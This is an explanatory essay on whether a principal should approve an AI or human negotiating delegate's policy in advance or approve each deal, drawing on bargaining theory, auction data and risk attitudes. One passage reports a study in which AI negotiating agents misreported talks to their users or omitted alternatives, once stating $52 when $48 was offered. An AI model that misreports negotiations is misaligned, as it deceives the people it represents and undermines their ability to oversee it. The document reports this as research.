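# Approving a Delegate's Negotiation Policy in Advance versus Approving Each Deal

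## What it means to approve a policy and to approve a deal

People often bargain through someone else, as when a homeowner sells through an estate agent or a company settles a lawsuit through its lawyers. The principal is the person or organisation being represented, and the delegate is whoever negotiates for them. The delegate can also be an AI. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long market among the AI company's employees, AI delegates closed 186 deals without going back to their principals for approval.

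A principal can approve a delegate's policy, or way of bargaining, before the talks start, accepting that it will sometimes lead to a poor deal or none. Or she can review each result and approve or reject it. The two judgments can differ. For example, a tough policy may be worth adopting even if it sometimes fails to sell to a buyer who would have paid enough.

### The vocabulary of bargaining

If keeping a used bicycle is worth $100 to its owner, she gains by selling it for anything above $100. That figure is her reservation value, the worst terms she would accept rather than have no deal. The buyer's reservation value is the most he would pay. If that is $150, any price between $100 and $150 leaves both better off than no sale, and those prices make up the zone of possible agreement. Sometimes there is no such zone. Rowe's *More Terms in Negotiation*, an MIT teaching sheet, defines the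 bargaining range as the distance between the two reservation values and notes that it can be negative, in which case nobody settles unless a reservation value changes.

A reservation value depends on what would happen without a deal. Negotiation teachers call the best of those possibilities the BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Sebenius (2017) points out in *BATNAs in Negotiation* that, contrary to some common misreadings, the alternative may be a deal with someone else or further talks with the same person. On his account, a party should accept no deal worth less than the expected value of whatever would follow a "no". The bicycle seller's $100 might therefore reflect the use she would get from the bicycle, or her chances with the next caller, and it can change during the talks.

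An impasse is a negotiation that ends without a deal, for any reason. A walkaway is an impasse that the delegate causes by deliberately ending the talks. Refusing an offer is a walkaway only if the refusal is final. Sebenius distinguishes a final "no" from a tactical one and from one that gives a party time to improve its position away from the table.

A policy is a rule that fixes what the delegate will offer, accept and refuse in every situation it may meet. "Start high" is not a policy in this sense, because it leaves open what the delegate does when the buyer counters with $140. A mandate, meaning the limits and instructions a principal gives in advance, is not a policy either. For example, the mandate "Sell for no less than $100" rules out some deals but leaves the delegate many policies to choose from, some much more likely than others to end in impasse.

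### Two policies for one bicycle

Suppose that the buyer's maximum is equally likely to be $150, $200 or $250, and that the delegate cannot tell which. The seller is weighing two policies. Under the flexible policy the delegate asks a firm $150; under the hard policy it asks a firm $200. "Firm" means that the delegate takes nothing less and ends the talks if the buyer refuses. A buyer who faces a price equal to his maximum buys. (Asking a dollar less would remove the tie and change almost nothing.)

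| Buyer's maximum | Seller's gain, flexible policy | Seller's gain, hard policy |
|---|---|---|
| $150 | $50 | $0 (impasse) |
| $200 | $50 | $100 |
| $250 | $50 | $100 |
| Average | $50 | $66.67 |

The flexible policy always produces a sale and a gain of $50 over the seller's reservation value. The hard policy produces a gain of $100 two times in three and nothing otherwise, which averages $66.67. At a firm $250, only one buyer in three would pay, so the $150 gain would average $50, with twice as many impasses as the hard policy. If the seller cares about her average gain, $200 is the best firm price she can set.

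Every possible buyer values the bicycle at more than $100, so a zone of possible agreement always exists. Whenever the hard policy ends in impasse, the two sides have therefore missed a possible deal. In those cases the buyer's maximum is $150, and any price between $100 and $150 would have left both sides better off than no deal.

The policy is also better only for the seller. It raises her average gain by $16.67 but cuts the buyer's from $50 to $16.67, so their joint gain falls. Someone who cared about the joint gain would choose the flexible policy, but the delegate works for the seller.

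### Endorsing a policy and endorsing a deal

Policy-level endorsement means that the principal approves a policy before the negotiation, including all of its possible results. A seller who endorses the hard policy endorses both a two-in-three chance of gaining $100 and a one-in-three chance of gaining nothing. If she approves of the $100 but reserves judgment on the chance of gaining nothing, she has not yet endorsed the policy.

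Deal-level endorsement is her approval of one particular result, and it takes two forms that are easy to confuse. She may give or refuse consent before the deal binds her, as when the delegate brings back a price of $150. Or she may judge the result afterwards, when the buyer has left with or without the bicycle. There is no deal without her consent. Her later judgment doesn't change the deal, but it may well affect whether she uses the same delegate again.

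Liking a result is also different from having authorised it. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a study of AI shopping agents, represents the two with separate functions. The function φ(p, u) scores from 0 to 1 how well a product p fits the preferences of a user u. The function π(p, e, u) gives the most that the agent may appropriately do without asking, given its evidence e. In the study, π depends on whether the evidence settles the user's stated concern, whether the user could undo a wrong purchase, how the price compares with the user's ceiling, and whether time is really short. An agent can thus buy exactly the right thing without permission. The reverse causes more trouble in negotiation, because a principal can have fully authorised something that produces a result she dislikes.

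Commercial AI products already offer both advance and case-by-case approval. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Anthropic's Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". Outside the mode in which it controls a remote browser, OpenAI's ChatGPT required explicit approval of every action covered by a permissions policy, and the paper reports finding no way to grant it in advance.

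The Agent Payments Protocol, a technical standard for purchases by AI agents, uses one signed credential to set the conditions under which an agent may buy while the user is away, and another to record the user's approval of a specific cart with its exact items. Approving the cart is pure deal-level consent. The advance credential is closer to a mandate than to policy-level endorsement, because it limits what the agent may buy, and a user can sign it without knowing how hard the agent will bargain within those limits or how often it will fail to make a deal.

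### Ex ante, interim and ex post

Economists distinguish three stages at which a judgement can take place. Ex ante, nobody has learned any private information yet. At the interim stage, each person knows his or her own situation but not the other's. Ex post, everyone knows the facts. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compared six concepts of efficiency, which differ in the stage at which people assess their own welfare and in whether the concept accounts for people's incentives to hide what they know.

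Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), illustrates the distinction with one seller and one buyer. The seller values an object at $0 or $80 and the buyer values it at $100 or $20, with even odds in each case, and each knows only their own value. A mediator asks both for their values, then applies a rule that determines whether they trade and at what price. Always splitting the difference does not work, because a seller whose value is $0 does better by claiming $80.

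Under the rule Myerson prefers from the ex ante standpoint, an eager seller, whose value is $0, and an eager buyer, whose value is $100, always trade at $50. If only one of them is eager, they trade with probability 5/6, at the reluctant trader's value. Each trader's expected gain is $16.67, and no rule that gives people reason to be honest offers both of them more.

That is the judgment ex ante. A seller who has learned that her value is $80 judges the same rule differently, because she never makes a profit under it. She would prefer a rule under which she sells to an eager buyer with a probability of only 5/8 but at $90, which is worth $3.13 to her on average. To a trader who does not yet know which kind she will be, that second rule is worth $15.63, less than the first. Ex post, the first rule is also open to the objection that one time in twelve the traders miss a trade that would have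 benefited them both. Myerson judges the efficiency of the rule, not of the single allocation, and by that test the lost trades do not count against the rule, because no workable rule loses fewer.

Holmstrom and Myerson give an example in which everyone governed by an efficient rule may still vote to reject it, and they call a rule "durable" if it withstands such a vote. The stages carry over directly to a delegate's instructions, but the results about efficiency do not, because Holmstrom and Myerson's rules govern both parties and a negotiation policy governs only one.

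The bicycle seller knows her own value from the start, so her ex ante and interim standpoints coincide. They can differ if she has yet to learn that value. For example, she may have to move abroad, in which case an unsold bicycle would be worth $20 to her instead of $100. If she finds out that she is moving, and the buyer is unchanged, the flexible policy gains her $130, while the hard policy gains her $180 two times in three, or $120 on average. The flexible policy is now the better one.

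Deal-level consent does not fit neatly into any of these stages. A seller whose delegate brings back $150 knows the price but not whether this buyer would have paid $250, so she decides with some of the uncertainty unresolved. What she learns afterwards also depends on the policy. Under the flexible policy, every buyer accepts, and she learns nothing from the sale about how much more he would have paid. Under the hard policy, only the buyer with a maximum of $150 refuses, so she can identify him from a refusal and knows that a deal was possible. Measured against what each buyer would have paid, the flexible policy forgoes more on average ($50, against $33.33 for the hard policy), but she discovers losses only under the hard policy.

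### The refusals that consent does not reach

A principal who only approves or rejects proposed deals never sees the offers her delegate refused, so she can block a deal but cannot reverse a decision to walk away. As long as the delegate bargains the same way as before, requiring her consent can add impasses but cannot remove any.

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement in its experiments with AI negotiators. An agent that accepted an offer had to ask its user for consent. It could also consult its user before rejecting an offer, but didn't have to. Another language model played the user, who saw her private exchange with the agent but not the talks between the two agents. In about 13% of runs, the agent misreported the talks to its user or left out an important alternative. The rate ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46%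 for Claude Haiku 4.5. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the other side had offered $48.

Even if the delegate is honest, approving each deal doesn't show the seller how well the policy works overall. The bicycle seller would approve every $150 deal under the flexible policy and every $200 deal under the hard one, so she couldn't tell from her approvals that the hard policy loses a third of its sales. When no sale took place, she would notice that she still had the bicycle, but she wouldn't know whether a deal had been possible.

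She could tell the delegate to report every offer before refusing it. That extends her consent to refusals, which helps if the buyer counters with $140. But if he hears a firm $200 and leaves without making an offer, the delegate has nothing to report, even if the buyer would have paid a price she would have accepted.

Suppose she approved the hard policy knowing the odds, the delegate followed it exactly, and the buyer turned out to be the one with $150. Before anyone knew which buyer it would be, the hard policy was worth $16.67 more to her on average than the flexible one, but with this buyer it left her $50 worse off. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School teaches that where both parties would prefer some settlement to impasse, reaching one is optimal. By that standard the delegate failed her, even though it did what she had approved. What, then, may she say about the result?

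## Why a policy worth approving still produces bad results

The bicycle seller can call the failed sale a bad result and still stand by the policy. Before she knew which buyer would come, she accepted a one-in-three chance of doing $50 worse than under the flexible policy in return for a two-in-three chance of doing $50 better. The buyer with a maximum of $150 was the one-in-three case. His arrival doesn't show that she misjudged the odds or that the policy was a poor choice at those odds.

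### What results imply about a policy

Suppose a principal compares policies A and B case by case, where a case covers everything that affects the result apart from the policy itself, such as the buyer's maximum. If she gains at least as much from A as from B in every case, then her average gain from A is at least as large as from B, however likely each case is, so she should endorse A over B.

A policy can have a higher average and still do worse in some cases, as the hard policy does with the $150 buyer. She can infer from a higher average only that the policy does better in at least one case that might really happen.

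She can't avoid this by looking for a firm price that is best with every buyer, because there isn't one. The best price is $150 with a $150 buyer, $200 with a $200 buyer, and $250 with a $250 buyer. Whichever of these she approves, she will wish she had approved a different one if the buyer is either of the other two.

The first implication holds only under two conditions, which are easy to overlook. First, the cases must be the same under both policies. If advertising a firm $200 keeps some people from calling, the price affects who calls as well as what they pay, and a fair comparison has to count the callers she lost. Second, she must compare A's results with B's results, not with having no deal. Every sale under the flexible policy is better than no deal, but the hard policy is still better on average.

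### One failed sale and three verdicts

How she judges a single result therefore depends on what she compares it with. In the sale that failed, the delegate asked a firm $200, and the buyer, who would have paid at most $150, left.

Compared with no deal, she lost nothing, because she still has a bicycle worth $100 to her. Apart from the time and expense of the talks, only a sale below $100 can look bad on this comparison, so an impasse never does.

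She ended up $50 worse off than if the delegate had sold at $150, the best deal available in hindsight. By the same measure, she also loses $50 on a successful sale if the delegate accepts $200 from a buyer who would have paid $250. To get the best deal every time, the delegate would have to know each buyer's maximum.

She also lost $50 compared with what the flexible policy would have yielded. That loss depends on which alternative she was considering. If she had been choosing between a firm $200 and a firm $250, the same failed sale would have cost her nothing, because the $250 price would have failed too.

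The table gives the seller's gain under the hard policy minus each of the three comparisons.

| Buyer's maximum | Against no deal | Against the best deal in hindsight | Against the flexible policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 (impasse) | $0 | −$50 | −$50 |
| $200 | +$100 | $0 | +$50 |
| $250 | +$100 | −$50 | +$50 |
| Average | +$66.67 | −$33.33 | +$16.67 |

Single results differ from column to column, but the hard policy is better in all three. The flexible policy would average +$50, −$50 and $0 in them, which is $16.67 less than the hard policy each time. The gap stays the same because, in any given row, each comparison subtracts the same amount from both policies. A seller will therefore choose the hard policy whichever comparison she prefers, as long as she averages over all the buyers instead of judging the policy by a single row.

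The Program on Negotiation's standard is a milder test in hindsight because it requires a deal, but not the best one for her. The hard policy fails it with the $150 buyer and the flexible policy always passes, so a principal might decide to insist on the standard in every negotiation and give up $16.67 on average. That works in the bicycle example because a deal is always possible. Negotiators often don't know whether any deal is possible, and then two self-interested sides can't always meet the standard, however much money they would give up.

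### Why self-interested negotiators must miss some deals

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved this in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* for a buyer and a seller of a single object. Each knows what the object is worth to them but only the odds of the other's possible values. The two values are independent, so neither side can infer anything about the other's value from their own. Each value can fall anywhere within some interval, and the two intervals overlap, so a mutually beneficial deal may or may not be possible. Both sides care only about their average gain. Taking part is voluntary, in the sense that nobody who knows their own value expects to lose by it, and no outsider puts in money.

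Economists call a procedure "ex post efficient" if the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that, under the conditions above, no bargaining procedure is ex post efficient when both sides pursue their own interests.

The revelation principle makes it possible to cover every bargaining procedure at once. Suppose two negotiators each haggle in the way that serves them best against the other. A mediator could instead ask both in private for their true values, work out how they would have haggled, and put the same result into effect. If one of them could gain by lying to the mediator, that person could also have gained by haggling differently, and so wasn't haggling in the best way after all. It is therefore enough to work out what a mediator can achieve when both negotiators must have a reason to be honest.

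Getting traders to report their values honestly is expensive. Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, in hundreds of dollars, and the mediator wants to arrange every beneficial trade. A seller who reports a value of 0.5 then sells with probability 0.5, since half of the buyers have a higher value. A seller whose true value is 0.4 could also report 0.5, and each sale would be worth 0.1 more to her than to a seller whose true value is 0.5. To keep her honest, the mediator must leave her at least 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 better off on average than the seller at 0.5.

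The same reasoning applies at every step down from the top of the range. A seller with value s sells with probability 1 − s, so as the steps shrink, the extra amounts add up to the integral of (1 − t) from s to 1, which is (1 − s)²/2. Averaged over all sellers, that is 1/6. A buyer with value b must likewise expect at least b²/2, which also averages 1/6. For both sides to report honestly, they must therefore expect a combined average of at least 1/3.

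The trades themselves bring in only half as much. If every beneficial trade takes place, the average gain over all pairs is 1/6, counting zero for pairs where the buyer values the object less than the seller does. The mediator is therefore short by 1/6, which is the minimum subsidy Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated for this example. Without that subsidy, either the seller with the highest value or the buyer with the lowest would expect a loss and stay away.

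For other distributions, let F₁(t) be the probability that the seller's value is below t, and F₂(t) the same probability for the buyer. The shortfall is the integral of (1 − F₂(t))F₁(t) from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest. It is positive whenever the buyer's and seller's ranges of possible values overlap.

### How much the best procedure loses

Without a subsidy, some beneficial trades have to be given up, and the best ones to give up are those between people whose values are nearly equal. These trades create little gain, but allowing them makes exaggeration safer for everyone with a more favourable value, which raises the payments needed to keep those people honest. In the uniform example, Myerson and Satterthwaite found that total gain is greatest when trade happens only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4.

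A simple game that Chatterjee and Samuelson had already studied achieves this. The buyer and the seller simultaneously name a price, and they trade at the average of the two only if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing strategy alone, a seller with value s asks (2/3)s + 1/4 and a buyer with value b offers (2/3)b + 1/12. A seller at 0.40 therefore asks about 0.52, and a buyer at 0.60 offers about 0.48. They don't trade, even though neither made a mistake and any price between 0.40 and 0.60 would have suited them both.

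Each pair of values can be plotted as a point in a square with sides of length 1. Trade would be beneficial wherever the buyer's value is higher, which is half of the square. But trade happens only where the buyer's value is higher by at least 1/4. That region is a triangle whose two short sides measure 3/4, so its area is 9/32. As a result, 7/16 of the beneficial trades never happen.

The loss in value is much smaller. The trades that happen produce an average gain of 9/64 per pair, which is 27/32 of the possible 1/6. The buyer's value exceeds the seller's by an average of 0.5 in completed trades, but by only about 0.12 in missed ones.

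A principal who sees only an impasse can't tell whether a deal was possible. Of every 32 pairs, 23 end without a deal, and for 16 of those no deal was possible. The chance that a given impasse was a missed opportunity is therefore 7 in 23, or about 30%.

The procedure described so far is best for the two sides together, but a seller who can make a firm offer can do better for herself. Her best price is halfway between her own value and 1, so if her value is 0.40, she would ask 0.70. Her average gain over all her possible values rises from about 0.070 to 0.083, so this is the policy she has most reason to approve. However, it misses more deals than the jointly best procedure. Only a quarter of pairs trade, and half of the beneficial trades fail.

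One side alone could ensure that no worthwhile deal is missed. If the seller's delegate always asked exactly her reservation value, every buyer who valued the object more would buy it, but she would gain nothing from any sale, so she has no reason to approve that policy. Under the theorem's conditions, any pair of policies that both principals would want to keep, given the other's policy, must sometimes end in an impasse that looks avoidable afterwards. A principal who counts every such impasse as a policy failure therefore rejects all of these pairs, including the best one.

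The size of the unavoidable loss depends on the distribution of values. In *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved that the best achievable procedure secures at least half of the possible gains, whatever the distributions. They also constructed cases in which no procedure secures more than about half, so the loss can be much larger than the 5/32 in the uniform example.

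### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem doesn't cover the bicycle sale, because the seller's $100 and the buyers' maximums don't overlap. She didn't have to risk an impasse but did so because it paid, so she can't defend the failed sale as unavoidable.

The values must also be able to fall anywhere in their intervals. Myerson and Satterthwaite gave a counterexample in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with even odds. The rule "sell at 2 if both are willing" produces every beneficial trade, since the only one is between a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3. If every value in between is also possible, however small its probability, no procedure works perfectly. Even with only two possible values on each side, a perfect procedure may not exist, as the lost trades in the example from Myerson's Nobel lecture show.

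A more far-reaching objection is that Myerson and Satterthwaite assumed an extra dollar is worth the same to a trader however much he has already gained or lost. Garratt and Pycia (2023), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped that assumption and showed that fully efficient trade is possible if the traders are sufficiently averse to risk, if what they will pay for the object depends strongly enough on how much money they have (a wealth effect), or if private information makes little difference to how much they value things. They argue that realistic levels of risk aversion can be enough, even when each side knows a good deal that the other doesn't.

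Risk aversion would help because a trader who asks for more than his true value risks losing an acceptable deal for the chance of a better price. The more he dislikes gambles, the less incentive he needs to be honest. An individual selling her only house may therefore be further from the theorem's assumptions than a company that sells thousands of items and cares mainly about the average.

Garratt and Pycia's slides on efficient bilateral trade list other exceptions from earlier work, including correlated values, less one-sided initial ownership, and trade in many goods at once. The problem also almost disappears when there are many buyers and sellers. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a procedure that McAfee proposed in 1992 for such markets. It works out how many trades should take place and, if necessary, drops the pair with the least to gain and uses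 their bids to set the prices for everyone else. Each trader's best strategy is then to bid honestly, and the market loses at most one trade of little value.

People may also be less selfish than the theorem assumes. *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries* (2025) models traders who partly consider what would happen if everyone behaved as they do. Such traders may not fully exploit their private information, and may therefore complete more of the beneficial trades.

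The theorem covers only one source of missed deals. Two sides can also miss a deal because they have committed to incompatible demands, even when both know that a deal is possible.

### Missed deals in practice

*The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) measured how often this happens in the American wholesale market for used cars. The data cover about 265,000 attempts to sell a car at six auction houses between 2007 and 2010. Dealers made about half of these attempts, and large institutions such as banks and rental companies made the rest. Each car goes to auction with a secret minimum price. If the highest bid is below that price, the bidder can choose to bargain. The auction house then usually telephones the seller, who can accept the bid, end the talks or name a higher price. The two sides exchange offers by telephone until one accepts or gives up.

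The records don't show what a car was worth to either side, so Larsen inferred the spread of buyers' values from the auction prices and limits on sellers' values from their responses to the first offer. A seller who accepts a bid presumably values the car at no more than the bid, and one who ends the talks presumably values it at no less. This method gives ranges rather than exact figures.

About 35% of negotiations over dealers' cars failed. In 17% to 23% of all negotiations, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did but still didn't get it. These missed deals made up 49% to 64% of the failures, compared with 58% to 69% for institutional sellers. For dealers' cars, the loss was $422 to $1,139 per negotiation, or 17% to 23% of the gains from perfect bargaining. *The losses from failed negotiations* (Larsen, 2019), a summary for a general audience, compared losses of this size with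 the auction house's fees of about $300 per car.

The theorem explains very little of this. Larsen calculated that, with the same buyers and sellers, the best voluntary and unsubsidised procedure would fall short of perfect bargaining by only $9 to $59 per negotiation. It would still miss some beneficial trades, but mostly ones with little to gain. Actual bargaining fell short of that procedure by a further $377 to $1,123. A delegate who returned from one of these negotiations without a deal could not justify it just by saying that some missed deals are inevitable.

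Larsen suggests several reasons for the gap. The negotiators may have settled into an inefficient pattern of play, or bargaining by alternating offers may be wasteful however people play it. The ideal procedure may also be too demanding to use in practice, because everyone involved would have to know the distributions of values and understand that honesty is in their interest. If so, some of the loss is avoidable only in theory. Larsen also warns that the uniform example common in textbooks may be a poor guide to real markets. In the car market, most sellers valued their cars well below what buyers would pay, so the theorem accounts for less of the loss.

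The same estimates show how a policy can serve one side and cause more impasses. Larsen estimates that if the buyer could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the buyer's expected gain would rise from roughly $830 to between $1,416 and $3,962, while the chance of a sale would fall from 65% to between 27% and 61%. Part of the change arises because the buyer could offer less than the auction price, which is otherwise the floor. Still, a buyer who could choose this arrangement in advance would have good reason to do so, even though more of his negotiations would fail.

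Ordinary consumers miss deals too. Freyberger and Larsen (2025), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets*, studied 12,012 negotiations from 2012 and 2013 over 36 products on eBay's "Best Offer" feature, which lets a buyer propose less than the listed price. When the buyer valued the item more than the seller did, at least 37% of negotiations for the median product ended without a deal. This minimum ranged from 18% to 54% across products.

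These figures rest on assumptions about what can be inferred from offers. If Freyberger and Larsen had assumed only that nobody accepts a losing price or refuses a profitable one, they could not have ruled out that every beneficial deal went through. They therefore also assumed that, among buyers facing the same list price, those who open with higher offers value the item at least as much as those who open lower, and that the possible gains from trade don't fall as the opening offer rises. They checked the data for contradictions of these assumptions and found none. For one popular mobile phone, 27.6% of negotiations ended in a sale, whereas a deal was possible in at least 50.8%, so at least 46% of the possible deals failed. A buyer's value in this study already allows for what he could get elsewhere, and a buyer whose deal failed may well have bought the same phone from someone else the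 next day.

Ranking markets by the share of possible deals they miss would be misleading, because some of those losses are unavoidable. In the uniform example even the best procedure misses 44% of possible deals, while eBay's median product misses at least 37%. Larsen's estimates imply that car dealers and their buyers missed only 21% to 26%. Yet the evidence of a large avoidable loss comes from the car market, where a better procedure could have captured almost all the gains. Freyberger and Larsen compared eBay with perfect bargaining, and didn't estimate how much of the shortfall a better procedure could remove.

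Experiments with AI negotiators also suggest that some missed deals have no compensating benefit. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading AI models, each playing both buyer and seller. Even the strongest model left some gains unrealised, as expected from the theorem. But the model that took the largest share of the gains also closed the most deals, opening with aggressive demands and then making measured concessions. As a buyer, the most accommodating model had both the smallest share of the gains and the lowest rate of deals. Five models are too few to establish a general rule, but the results do show that a high rate of impasse doesn't prove a delegate has bargained hard and effectively.

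Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller models to negotiate. Imitating examples of good bargaining roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but made them close fewer deals. A second stage of training, which rewarded them for their results, reversed the drop in deals but also some of the increase in their share. The researchers attribute this tradeoff to the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a deal at a loss.

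## How approval in advance deals with variation in outcomes

The hard policy earns the bicycle seller more on average than the flexible one, but its results vary from buyer to buyer. Before she approves it, she needs a rule for deciding whether the higher average is worth the risk.

### Four rules for a single sale

The simplest rule is to choose the policy with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each possible gain multiplied by its probability. The hard policy is better by this rule, with an expected value of $66.67 against $50. A seller who follows the rule is risk-neutral, meaning she would value the hard policy and a sure $66.67 equally.

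A second $50 may be worth less to the seller than the first. Expected utility accounts for this by assigning each gain a number, its utility, and averaging the utilities instead of the gains. Suppose her utility is the square root of her gain. A gain of $50 then has a utility of 7.07, a gain of $100 has a utility of 10, and an impasse has a utility of 0. The flexible policy has an expected utility of 7.07 and the hard policy 2/3 × 10 = 6.67, so the flexible policy is better for her. The hard policy is worth the same to her as a sure gain of $44.44.

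The ranking depends on how fast the utility curve flattens. If utility is the gain raised to a power a, the hard policy ranks higher when (2/3) × 100ᵃ is greater than 50ᵃ, or when a is above about 0.585. It therefore ranks lower under the square root (a = 0.5) and higher under expected value (a = 1).

A principal can also set a limit on the chance of impasse and pick the policy with the highest average among those that meet it. Any limit below one in three rules out the hard policy. If the limit is one in three or higher, she picks the hard policy because it has the highest average. A limit like this is easy to write into a mandate, but it counts an impasse that costs her $1 the same as one that costs her $1,000. A limit of zero would also be useless in most markets, because some negotiations fail whatever the delegate does.

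Under the fourth rule, the principal compares the policies by their average gain in the worst cases, choosing what share of cases to include, such as the worst tenth. In finance, this average is called conditional value at risk. The worst third of cases under the hard policy are all impasses, so the average of its worst tenth is $0. Its worst half consists of those impasses and some $100 sales, and averages $33.33. For any share α above one third, the average is 100(α − 1/3)/α dollars, which reaches $50 when α is two thirds. The flexible policy therefore does better by this rule unless the seller includes more than two thirds of cases, which hardly anyone worried about bad results would do.

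The worst-cases rule, unlike expected utility with a flattening curve, can suit a seller who values every dollar equally but still wants protection from bad outcomes. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this attitude "pure" risk aversion and illustrates it with a rescue centre that can reach only one of two accidents. The centre is certain to save one person at the first accident and has an even chance of saving three at the second. Every life counts the same, and the second choice saves 1.5 people on average, yet many people would choose the certain rescue. Thoma considers that choice neither irrational nor immoral. If that is right, a seller who prefers the flexible policy isn't necessarily making a mistake, even though she gives up $16.67 on average.

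### Ten sales instead of one

Now suppose she has ten bicycles, each worth $100 to her, and offers one to each of ten buyers whose maximums are independent. The flexible policy earns $500 for certain. The hard policy earns $100 for each buyer who accepts, and the probability that exactly k accept is C(10, k) × (2/3)ᵏ × (1/3)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k buyers out of ten.

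The hard policy earns less than $500 only if four or fewer buyers accept, which has a probability of 7.7%. There is a 13.7% chance that exactly five buyers accept and the two policies tie, and a 78.7% chance that the hard policy earns more. With a single sale, the hard policy had a 33% chance of doing worse.

If the square-root seller applies her utility to her total gain, she now prefers the hard policy. With ten bicycles, the flexible policy has an expected utility of √500 = 22.36, and the hard policy has one of 25.64, the same as a certain $658. She prefers the hard policy even with two bicycles. The flexible policy then has an expected utility of √100 = 10, and the hard policy has 4/9 × 14.14 for two sales plus 4/9 × 10 for one, or 10.73.

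| | One sale, flexible | One sale, hard | Ten sales, flexible | Ten sales, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain | $50 | $66.67 | $500 | $666.67 |
| Average square-root utility | 7.07 | 6.67 | 22.36 | 25.64 |
| Chance of at least one impasse | 0% | 33% | 0% | 98% |
| Chance of earning less than the flexible policy | n/a | 33% | n/a | 7.7% |
| Average of the worst tenth of cases | $50 | $0 | $500 | $400 |

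The wording of a limit on risk therefore matters a good deal. As the seller adds bicycles, the hard policy looks worse if she limits the chance of any impasse at all, but better if she limits the chance of earning less than the flexible policy would have earned. A seller who reviews her ten sales one at a time will, on average, find more than three failures, even when the total is well above $500.

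Ten sales are too few for a very cautious seller to prefer the hard policy. If she judges each policy by its average result in the worst tenth of cases, the flexible policy is still better by $100. The hard policy is better if she averages over the worst 32% of cases, whereas with one sale she had to average over more than two thirds. With thirty sales, the hard policy is also better in the worst tenth.

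Repeated sales help the hard policy because its average is higher than the flexible policy's, and they help a policy without that advantage much less. Holding firm at $250 averages $50 a sale, the same as the flexible policy, but does worse than the flexible policy 67% of the time with one sale and 56% of the time with ten.

### Samuelson's argument against safety in numbers

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered some lunch colleagues a bet on a coin toss in which they stood to win $200 or lose $100. One of them turned it down because he would feel the loss of $100 more than the gain of $200, but said he would accept a hundred such bets because he would then feel virtually sure to come out ahead. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson argued that people who reason in this way are often making a mistake.

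He was right about the odds, since the chance of coming out ahead over a hundred tosses is above 99%. But the most he could lose had grown from $100 to $10,000. Samuelson pointed out that someone who maximises expected utility has to weigh every result by its utility, including the very unlikely and very bad ones, and can't consider only the probability of a gain. The same warning applies to the 7.7% above, because the hard policy can fall behind by as much as $500 over ten sales, against $50 over one.

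Samuelson also showed that choosing whichever of two options is more likely to leave you better off can produce a circular ranking. Suppose that X is slightly more likely to bring a small gain than a large loss, Y changes nothing, and Z is slightly more likely to bring a small loss than a large gain. By this rule, X beats Y and Y beats Z. But Z also beats X, because X does better only when X brings a small gain and Z brings a small loss, which happens just over a quarter of the time.

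His theorem concerns a person who would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth the series could produce. He proved that such a person should refuse any series of independent bets of that kind. The proof works backwards from the last bet. The person would rather not take that bet, whatever happened in the earlier ones, so a series of ten is worse than a series of nine. For the same reason, nine is worse than eight, and so on down to taking no bets at all.

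For the bicycle seller, taking the bet means using the hard policy for a sale, and refusing it means using the flexible one. The theorem doesn't apply to the square-root seller because she wouldn't refuse the bet at every level of past gains. She prefers the flexible policy for one more sale only if her gains so far are below about $2.09. Each successful sale gains her at least $50, so after a single success she would choose the hard policy for the next sale. Samuelson allowed for such cases in a footnote, warning that a long series may be acceptable if the single bet becomes acceptable at higher incomes and the penalty for losses at lower incomes isn't infinite.

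For other sellers, variation matters even over many sales. If a seller's utility for a total gain of x dollars is 1 − e^(−x/60), each sale under the hard policy is worth a sure $46.69 to her, however much she has already gained. That is less than $50, so she should choose the flexible policy whether she sells one bicycle or a thousand.

Which kind of seller is more common is partly an empirical question. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) concluded that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility and "quite usual". *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (Whelan, 2024) revisits the problem for people who mind a gamble of a given size less as they grow richer. This group includes the square-root seller but not the seller whose hard sales are always worth $46.69.

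Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1. An insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles its greatest possible loss. Dividing the risk among more owners reduces it for each of them. Sellers can also share risk. Suppose ten sellers, each with one bicycle and a utility equal to the square root of the money they receive, use the hard policy and share the proceeds equally. Each has an expected utility of 8.11, compared with 6.67 under the hard policy without sharing and 7.07 under the flexible policy.

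### How people judge repeated risks

It makes mathematical sense to judge repeated risks by their total outcome, but people often don't. Redelmeier and Tversky (1992), in *On the Framing of Multiple Prospects*, asked college students whether they would play a gamble five times, each with an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $500. *Myopic loss aversion* (Klos, 2013) reports that 63% accepted. Another group was shown the possible totals from the same five plays, ranging from a 3% chance of winning $10,000 to a 3% chance of losing $2,500, and 83% accepted. Redelmeier and Tversky also found that physicians chose differently when they considered problems case by case than when they considered the broader picture.

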